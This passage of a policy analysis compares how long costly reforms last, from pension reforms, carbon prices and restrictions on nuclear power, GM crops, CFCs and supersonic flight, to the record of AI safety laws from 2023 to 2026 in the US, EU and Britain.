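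The comparison is encouraging for AI rules that put modest costs on a few companies. It also suggests watching for quiet lobbying, since a company that dislikes an industrial carbon price can ask for a freeze or a looser standard without seeking the public victory that opponents of the consumer charge wanted.

### Why some American reforms lasted

"The passage of a reform does not settle anything," Patashnik wrote, as quoted in *Remaking Political Institutions* (Patterson, 2020). The reforms in Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* fared very differently after they passed.

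Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes in 1978, and at the end of 1984 it closed the agency that had controlled them. New airlines entered, and old ones spent heavily on hub airports that made sense only in an open market. Soon the old agency was gone, and the industry was not united in wanting it back. The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, removed many special deductions in return for lower rates but left the same congressional committees in charge of the tax code. Lobbyists went back to those committees, and Congress made thousands of changes to the code over the next two decades.

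Farm reform fared worse. A 1996 law ended subsidies that rose when crop prices fell and instead gave farmers fixed payments that would shrink over time. Farmers liked it while prices were high. When prices dropped in 1998, Congress sent emergency money, and in 2002 it restored price-linked support. A 1988 law that gave older Americans better cover for very large medical bills collapsed fastest. Wealthier pensioners had to pay up to $800 a year extra, and the charge began before most of the benefits did. The largest pensioners' association supported the law, but many of its members were furious, and Congress repealed nearly all of it within 17 months.

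Patashnik's explanation, that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests, fits these cases well. A simpler explanation, that reforms last when people benefit early, fits nearly as well. Airline deregulation lowered fares quickly, while the medical law charged people before they saw benefits. Airline deregulation also needed no continuing enforcement, because it removed rules. Most AI safety rules would need continuing enforcement and frequent revision, so tax reform is the closer parallel.

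### Comparing the cases

The entries below are judgements about each policy around the time it was adopted or, for the British solar subsidy and the Canadian consumer charge, when the government ended it.

| Case | Electoral safety | Policy certainty | Coalition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US payroll tax schedule, 1935 | High | Low; reserve disputed from the start | Business and many legislators opposed the reserve | Undone by eight laws |
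| British pension plan, 1985 | High | Never tested | Employers refused the cost | Dropped |
| US pension reform, 1983 | Low, but a crisis gave cover | High; separate tax and fund | Business, unions and both parties | Tax still in force |
| Canadian pension reform, 1998 | High; opposition divided | High; provinces could block changes | Ottawa and provinces with opposing allies | Lasted |
| German solar tariffs | Fairly high; shared blame | High for existing owners only | Main parties, states and cooperatives | Rewritten, still supported |
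| British solar tariffs | High | Low for new owners | Small industry, unorganised households | Closed to newcomers |
| German coal exit | Fairly high; shared blame | Fairly high; negotiated terms | Unions, regions and companies | In force, partly accelerated |
| Australian carbon price | Low | Low; repeal already promised | Labor, Greens and independents | Repealed after two years |
| Canadian consumer charge | Low by 2025 | Low by 2025 | No organised defenders of the rebate | Ended after six years |
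| Canadian industrial price | Higher; few voters pay | Moderate; varies by province | Federal government, some industry | Kept, weaker in places |
| US airline reform, 1978 | High; fares soon fell | High; old agency closed | New airlines and passengers | Lasted |
| US tax reform, 1986 | High; both parties agreed | Low; easy to amend | Scattered after passage | Eroded |
| US farm reform, 1996 | High while prices were high | Low | Farmers, until prices fell | Reversed |
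| US medical cover, 1988 | Low | Low | Leaders without their members | Repealed |

A government's electoral safety does not explain well which policies lasted. The British government that cut solar support was at least as safe as the German governments that kept it. The strength of the coalition behind a policy explains more. The pension reforms that lasted had the consent of groups that could have wrecked them, whereas Australia's main opposition party never accepted the carbon price. But hindsight makes this pattern look clearer than it is, because it is easy to call a coalition weak once its policy has collapsed. Canada's consumer carbon charge, for example, looked fairly secure in 2021.

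The choice of cases creates a further bias. Scholars and journalists write about dramatic repeals and surprising successes, not about a tax that has been in force for thirty years without attracting notice. Suppose governments repeal 10 policies out of 100, and researchers study five of the repealed policies and five of the survivors. A reader would think that half of all such policies fail. The World Bank counted 80 carbon taxes and emissions trading systems in operation in 2025, so outright repeal, as in Australia, is much rarer than one would expect from the attention it gets.

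Leaving out policies that never passed creates the opposite bias. Every reform in Patashnik's book had already won a majority, and looking only at such reforms makes costly policies seem easier to adopt than they are. Jacobs chose pension reforms by governments that had some protection from voters, to see what else mattered. That is a sensible way to test the role of organised groups, but it can't show whether governments ever invest for the long term without such protection.

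## Histories of restrictions on a technology

A pension reform or a carbon price mostly moves money between people, and the government can use some of it to compensate the losers. A ban on a technology usually raises no money, and society gives up whatever the technology would have produced. Few people notice this loss because they never had the products or services the ban prevented. Limits on AI computation or a halt on frontier models would cause the same kind of loss.

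Democracies have accepted the costs of restricting a technology for decades at a time. Germany closed its nuclear power stations, the European Union kept nearly all genetically modified crops out of its fields, and every country agreed to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its land since 1973.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

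In 1975, 28,000 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, and stopped its construction. The movement helped found the Green Party five years later, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). When the Greens entered government with the Social Democrats in 1998, they wanted to close existing reactors as well. But the operators had unlimited licences with strong legal guarantees, as the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, notes in *Nuclear Power in Germany*. The government therefore had to bargain with them.

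The 2000 deal, which became law in 2002, banned new plants and allotted the 19 existing reactors a total of 2,623 billion kilowatt-hours of output, equivalent to an average life of 32 years. Each plant had its own allotment, so checking compliance mostly meant measuring its output.

The Christian Democrats had promised to revoke Germany's deal to phase out nuclear power. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government allowed seven reactors to run for eight more years and the other ten for 14 more. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel suspended the extension within days, less than two weeks before an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state her party had governed for 58 years. The party still lost the state to the Greens. That summer, over 80% of the federal parliament voted to close eight reactors permanently and the rest by 2022. An energy crisis delayed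 the last three closures until April 2023.

The operators sued over the 2011 law, and Clean Energy Wire put their claims at more than €15 billion. The Constitutional Court upheld the exit but ruled that the companies deserved compensation, and they settled for about €2.43 billion, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Shareholders and taxpayers therefore shared part of the burden, while electricity customers and people living downwind of coal plants bore much of the rest.

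In a survey reported by Shelton (2025) in *German poll*, 55% of respondents wanted Germany to return to nuclear power and 36% did not. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the exit from nuclear power a "serious strategic mistake" (Nuclear Engineering International), but in March 2026 he ruled out reversing it. His Social Democratic partners refuse to reverse it, and a majority without them would need the votes of the far-right AfD, with which Merz will not work (DW, *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says*, 2026).

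The operators aren't asking for a reversal either. In June 2026, former plant managers wrote to Merz that restarting reactors was technically feasible, but conceded that the operators had no interest in doing so under current rules. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) says that a report they relied on, written with a pro-nuclear group, estimates that up to 14 reactors could run again. Even if that estimate is right, someone would have to stop the dismantling and pay for repairs.

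In 2003 Belgium passed a law to phase out nuclear power, but it still had working reactors when its parliament repealed the law in 2025. Spain planned to close its reactors by 2035 but may also reverse its plan. Parties that favour nuclear power won its general election on 29 November 2026, though Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) notes that energy was by no means the deciding issue. Germany's phase-out probably lasts partly because the country has dismantled its reactors. A halt on AI training would lack that protection if developers kept their chips and staff, because they could resume training within weeks.

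### European limits on genetically modified crops

European shoppers turned against genetically modified food in the late 1990s, soon after the "mad cow" scandal damaged their trust in food regulators. From 1998 to 2004, the EU approved no new modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals without good reason. The ruling had little effect on farming. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban an approved crop without showing that it is dangerous, and most have done so in all or part of their territory. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

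But the EU kept importing genetically modified crops while restricting their cultivation. It buys roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, most of it genetically modified, and feeds it to animals whose meat needs no special label. Livestock farmers therefore had little reason to fight the restriction. European plant breeders and the farmers who would have bought their seeds lost out, while growers in the Americas gained. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States.

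Officials can check for modified crops with a laboratory test that detects the inserted gene. Gene editing weakened this method because it can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign DNA behind. Tests often cannot distinguish such a plant from one that mutated naturally. Europe's highest court nevertheless ruled in 2018 that edited plants fell under the old rules for modified crops. Approval under those rules can take over ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026), a trade release from Food Online.

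The EU relaxed those rules in 2026. Plants whose changes could have come from conventional breeding will count as roughly equivalent to ordinary crops, while plants with more extensive modifications stay under the old law, as ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026) explains. OFI Magazine reports that a two-year implementation period will follow. The changes are partly meant to let European firms compete on equal terms and to reduce dependence on outsiders, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). The EU therefore kept its restrictions on the older technology but loosened them for a newer one that is harder to detect and that European seed companies wanted to sell.

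### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, but producers resisted wider limits. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC production. Later amendments required rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

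DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would leave the CFC business. It could make substitutes, which cost more and were harder for small competitors to copy. Hardly anyone would have bought these substitutes without a limit on CFCs. Customers paid somewhat more for refrigerators and car air conditioning but did not have to give up either. American officials estimated at the time that compliance would cost the country between $20 billion and $30 billion up to 2075 and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

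The treaty also made it hard for a rival country to profit by staying out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund paid poorer members' costs of switching away from CFCs. Every country in the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

Governments report their production, but scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air, without inspecting factories. In 2018, for example, researchers announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

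Sprinz and Tørstad call the regulation of ozone depletion a partial exception to the poor record of long-term global environmental policies. Few people still oppose the ban on CFCs, although the ozone hole over Antarctica may not close until about 2066. Opposition has moved to limits on hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to delay some of these limits.

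### Supersonic flight over the United States

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, called a sonic boom. In 1964, the US government produced more than 1,200 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test whether the public would tolerate them. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land to surveys of this kind.

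The ban on supersonic flight over land cost American industry little, because Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. The British and French makers of Concorde lost more, since they could no longer sell it for supersonic flights across America. In 1979 and 1980, the airline Braniff flew Concorde between Washington and Dallas, but below the speed of sound. Ordinary jets were a good substitute for most passengers because they were much cheaper to run. No foreign rival built a profitable overland business either, as other countries also objected to the noise. Enforcement was easy because people under the flight path could hear a violation.

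In June 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days, according to Business Jet Traveler's *White House Directs FAA To Lift Supersonic Overland Flight Ban*. The agency proposed a repeal on 2 July 2026, about seven months after that deadline. Its proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise standard, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). The public could comment until 17 August, and the order calls for final noise certification standards by June 2027, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes. The ban was apparently still in force in early December 2026.

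The FAA's reasons, which Beveridge & Diamond quote, include flight techniques that keep the boom from reaching the ground and "increased interest in civil supersonic flight". Much of that interest comes from Boom Supersonic, an American start-up that campaigned for repeal. Flying's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* also cites the aim of staying competitive with rivals such as China.

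The 1973 rule limited speed because fast aircraft were loud. Once aircraft could fly fast without disturbing anyone, the rule became hard to defend. Europe's crop law had a similar problem, because it regulated a technique instead of the risk from each plant. A compute threshold also uses a measurable quantity as a proxy for danger, though it could fail by missing dangerous models rather than restricting harmless ones.

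### Fear, weak industries and profitable substitutes

| | German nuclear power | EU modified crops | Ozone-depleting chemicals | US supersonic flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Operators, taxpayers, electricity users, people breathing polluted air | Plant breeders, some farmers | Chemical firms at first, then customers | Concorde's makers, would-be passengers |
| Substitute | Coal, gas, imports, renewables | Ordinary crops, imported modified feed | New chemicals, sold by the same firms | Slower, cheaper jets |
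| Did rivals gain? | Somewhat, by selling electricity | Yes, growers in the Americas | Little; trade limits prevented it | Hardly |
| How officials checked | Visible plants, metered output | Laboratory tests, labels | Production reports, air measurements | Audible booms, radar |
| Position in late 2026 | In force, widely regretted | Loosened for gene editing | In force worldwide | Repeal proposed |

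Public fear explains why governments adopted these restrictions better than it explains why they lasted. Fukushima revived Germany's nuclear exit within days, much as Jacobs's theory would predict for a disaster that makes a distant threat visible. But the exit has continued even after losing majority support. The ban on CFCs is the most secure of the four restrictions, though hardly anyone worries about CFCs any more. Americans found sonic booms more annoying than frightening, yet the ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted 53 years.

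The weakness of the affected industry is a better guide to whether a restriction survives. German nuclear operators won an extension when they still had 17 reactors to run, but don't want one now that none are running. For most of the life of the American supersonic ban, no American company was building a supersonic airliner, and repeal became a serious prospect only after one started. The EU loosened its rules after European seed companies gained something new to sell. This is partly policy feedback, because a restriction that closes an industry also removes the people who would lobby to reopen it. But the explanation doesn't fit CFCs, whose producers were large and well organised.

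A profitable substitute explains the CFC case. All four restrictions left people with some alternative, but only the CFC restriction let the firms it covered make money from the alternative. It is also the only one that no major government has tried to undo or loosen. Four cases are too few to show which cause matters most, especially as the CFC restriction also had the best verification and the strongest protection against foreign rivals.

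None of these explanations is encouraging for a halt on frontier models. The developers are large and growing, and they have no equally profitable product to sell instead. Customers could keep using older models, which would be good enough for many tasks, but the firms would lose the returns they expect from better ones. Foreign rivals could also gain unless they joined the halt and others could verify their compliance. Officials would have to monitor training by tracking chips, because training a model leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

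### A restriction can last without being wise

Germany's exit from nuclear power has lasted, but it has probably done more harm than good so far. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly records from power plants to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal, gas and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

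By a rough calculation, avoiding a nuclear disaster would justify closing eight reactors at a cost of €3 billion a year only if the disaster cost at least €2.8 trillion or so, more than half of what Germany produces in a year. The world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 15,000 years by 2011, with two major disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have one such disaster about every 940 years. Two disasters are too few to fix the rate precisely, and the calculation leaves out nuclear waste, but it supports Jarvis and colleagues' conclusion that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to think the exit worthwhile.

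WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives higher totals of 950 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026 and 24,000 early deaths. Those figures deserve more caution because WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power.

Defenders of the exit reply that the feared return to coal did not happen. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* on the first year after the final closures reports that renewable output rose by more than 30 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the last three reactors had produced the year before. Output from fossil fuels fell from 210 terawatt-hours to about 160. One consultancy estimated that keeping the reactors would have cut household bills by only about 1%.

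This is good evidence that closing the last three reactors did less harm than opponents had predicted. But it doesn't refute Jarvis and colleagues, who studied earlier closures and estimated what would have happened without them. Coal use can fall after a reactor closes and still be higher than it would have been with the reactor running. If Germany had kept the last three reactors and built the same wind and solar plants, it could have burned even less coal and gas, or imported less electricity.

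Some estimates of the cost of the nuclear exit are much too high. The engineer Jan Emblemsvåg estimated that Germany could have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors instead of rapidly expanding renewables. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues point out in *Critical response to the scientific article* that he added €309 billion of subsidies to the €387 billion that owners spent on renewable plants. The subsidies had paid for much of that spending, so he counted much of the money twice. Their objection undermines the €600 billion figure but has no bearing on the deaths from air pollution.

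A stronger defence would be that the anti-nuclear movement also won support for German renewable subsidies, which helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. That benefit might outweigh all the costs above. But Germany could perhaps have subsidised solar power without closing its reactors, and there is no way to test this.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of these technologies improved nearly as fast as AI. Concorde flew for 27 years without a successor, and new nuclear plants in Europe have tended to become more expensive. The benefit that Germans or Americans gave up each year therefore stayed roughly the same, whereas a halt on frontier models could mean giving up more every year, and the temptation to end the halt could grow as well.

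AI is also spreading through the whole economy, whereas modified crops mattered mainly to farmers and seed companies. Restricting a few seeds or aircraft creates only a few opponents, but banks, hospitals and software firms could all oppose a restriction on AI. They would have less to object to if it covered only models more advanced than the ones they already used.

These restrictions also required little military sacrifice. The American ban covers only civil aircraft, so the Air Force kept its supersonic fighters. Germany had already renounced nuclear weapons and relied on its allies' arsenals. An AI halt that exempted the armed forces would be easier to pass, but it would not cover some of the most dangerous uses.

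The four cases also omit proposed restrictions that never passed. In 2016, for example, 54% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to limit the life of their country's reactors to 45 years. A fair estimate of how often democracies give up a technology would have to count such defeats, but nobody keeps a full list of them.

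## The record of AI safety laws, 2023 to 2026

Germany's nuclear exit and the American ban on overland supersonic flight have been tested over decades, but the rules in the table below date from 2023 at the earliest. Governments have already revoked one set of these rules, postponed another and rewritten several more.

| Measure | Cost imposed | Legal form | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
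| Biden's AI order | Reports on very large training runs and safety tests | Executive order | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act | Risk assessments for AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions | State statute | May 2024 | Replaced by notice duties before it took effect |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; safety tests and incident reports for the most powerful models | EU regulation | July 2024 | In force since August 2025 |
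| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Tests, records and human oversight, for many kinds of firm | EU regulation | July 2024 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| British frontier AI bill | Never specified | Government promise | July 2024 | Never introduced |
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, shutdown ability, audits, limits on release | State bill | August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports | State statute | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
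| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State statute | December 2025 | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus annual outside audits | State statute | July 2026 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, continuous outside assessment, emergency halts | Federal bill | July 2026 | Not passed; under revision |

The Colorado law and the EU's high-risk rules deal mostly with unfair or unsafe decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, rather than disasters caused by frontier models. They are useful comparisons because they impose costs on many more firms than the frontier laws do.

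### An executive order and the office that outlived it

President Joe Biden's order required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president make demands of industry, so he didn't need a vote in Congress. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it never finished the rule.

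Revoking Biden's order didn't require a vote in Congress either. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. As with Australia's carbon price, companies had known for months that the duty it imposed might soon end.

The US AI Safety Institute, a testing office that the Biden administration launched in November 2023, lasted better. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to also guard against burdensome foreign regulation. In 2026, two members of Congress proposed raising its annual budget from $15 million to $100 million. Like the officials who protected Social Security during the war, CAISI had expertise that a new government could use. It also imposed no duties on companies, so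 they had little reason to want it closed.

The Trump administration became more worried about AI in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. On 12 June, his administration used its export control powers to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use a related model, Fable 5. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

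The Fable order was probably the costliest safety measure that any American government had imposed on a frontier developer, and it relied on powers that Congress had written for other purposes. It did not last, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public. An executive can act against an obvious danger within days, but it can drop the measure just as quickly.

### State laws that became cheaper before they passed

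California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. If a violation led to serious harm, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or $10 million for a $100 million model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

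Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which is also aimed at the largest models. SB 1047's cost therefore seems to have mattered more than his stated objection, although a group of experts he appointed after the veto had also recommended starting with disclosure.

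SB 53 requires large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must also send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and they face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The law has no shutdown requirement, no audits and no limit on release.

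New York's RAISE Act became less demanding for developers in much the same way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, removed the ban and replaced much of the text with language from California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers.

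In both states the governor was the decisive veto point, and the costliest provisions were removed before anything became law. A count of repeals would not show these removals, because neither legislature has repealed anything.

Costs then began to rise again. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The legislature passed it shortly after the Mythos announcement, which Bullock credits with a "remarkable shift" in the debate. This fits Jacobs's point about visible dangers. But the audits don't start until 2028, so the legislators who voted for them faced voters in November 2026, before any developer had paid for an audit.

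A law that requires little of companies can also prepare the way for a stricter one. An auditor needs a safety plan to check a company against, and SB 53 already made companies publish such plans. Bullock notes that a June 2026 federal draft took some of its disclosure rules almost word for word from SB 53. This is a modest form of policy feedback, in which SB 53 created a template for later laws rather than a constituency.

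### The attempts to override the states

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called *preemption*, so a state can lose a law that its legislature wants to keep. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without any federal rules in their place. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

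Probably few of those 99 senators opposed preemption under all circumstances. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the moratorium, proposed "one federal rulebook for AI" in March 2026. Biometric Update reports that her draft would also have placed a duty of care on developers and required protections for children. The moratorium that the Senate rejected almost unanimously in 2025 included nothing in exchange for preemption.

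Republican leaders in Congress tried again that autumn and failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement treating laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the proposed policy statement is a statute.

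The pressure may still have helped to weaken one law. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the Colorado AI Act on 9 April 2026, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, and the Justice Department also challenged the law in court. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably were not the main cause, since Polis had already backed a federal moratorium in 2025 and the legislature had already delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

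Industry argues for preemption on the grounds that dozens of different state laws slow the spread of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, so it can't be used to determine the cost of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

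In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models in their draft Great American AI Act. In exchange, federal law would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire outside auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

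In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Rep. Lori Trahan's office described this as "federalizing" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, supported preemption but looked to a House committee to write the bill, the Miami Herald reported.

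Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. No court has interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges might use it to strike down state laws well beyond the three that the federal duties would replace. Bullock thought replacing only those three would be reasonable, because a federal agency could write detailed audit rules that no state has the staff to write.

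The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July was close to such an exchange. Their FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its use, by finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law includes such a power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and either could be renewed only on a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, which would end improvised measures like the Fable order.

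On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws would stand if they protected people more than the federal law did. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which a federal ceiling would override. The change suits the Democratic majority in the House that meets in January, but it takes away most of what industry wanted from preemption.

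In less than 17 months, opponents of the state laws went from seeking ten years of preemption while offering nothing in return to facing a bill that would leave the stronger state laws alone. This happened partly because Congress has so many veto points, which have prevented a federal frontier safety law but have also protected the state laws from preemption. This protection would be weaker if one party controlled every veto point and agreed on what it wanted, but Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency throughout 2025 and 2026 and still could not pass preemption.

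### Europe's postponed deadlines

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and phased in the duties. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores exams, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots, from August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

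In the first half of 2025, Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in implementing the EU's AI Act. Kraus reports that the Trump administration also lobbied against the Act's implementation. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, complaining that unclear and overlapping rules would make it harder to compete. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay.

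The lack of technical standards was a practical reason too. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it is complying with the Act. Without one, it has to guess what regulators will accept. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard appeared that month, and the others were still in development.

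But missing standards can't be the whole explanation, because the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 without official standards. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026. It has not requested standards for them and instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, although following the code does not give developers a presumption of compliance.

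One likely difference is who pays to comply. A few companies, most of them American, develop the models subject to the heaviest of these duties, and several of them already published safety plans voluntarily. The high-risk rules affect banks, employers, hospitals and manufacturers in every member state, all of which can complain to their own governments. The duties on general-purpose models also had powerful European opponents, who failed to stop them. Kraus recounts that France, Germany and Italy tried to keep the duties out of the Act in 2023, and that a co-founder of Mistral warned that compliance costs could kill the company. It probably also helped that the duties had already started when the Commission proposed its delay, so developers had paid much of the cost of preparing for them.

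The same amendment made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. The ban took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It carried little electoral risk because such images have identifiable victims and the ban had hardly any respectable opponents.

The delay could amount to repeal if Europe keeps extending it. A job applicant rejected by faulty software in early 2027 will have no more protection from these rules than if they had been repealed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Supporters of the rules worry instead that Europe will postpone them again. If most of the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, governments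 will be able to justify another delay with the same reason as before. Congress similarly kept postponing Social Security tax increases in the 1940s, and Colorado's legislature postponed its AI law once before replacing it.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain is the clearest example of how delay can have the same effect as repeal. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the government said in the King's Speech that July that it would seek to legislate. Early in 2025, ministers delayed the bill, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration. By the summer they were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would take at least another year. Meanwhile, the government published a plan to promote AI and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

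On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

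A reasonable argument for this order is that protection from an AI disaster is a public good, and a British law would bind only a few of the companies that could cause one. But every country except the United States and China could make the same argument. California passed a law even though it also had reason to fear driving developers away.

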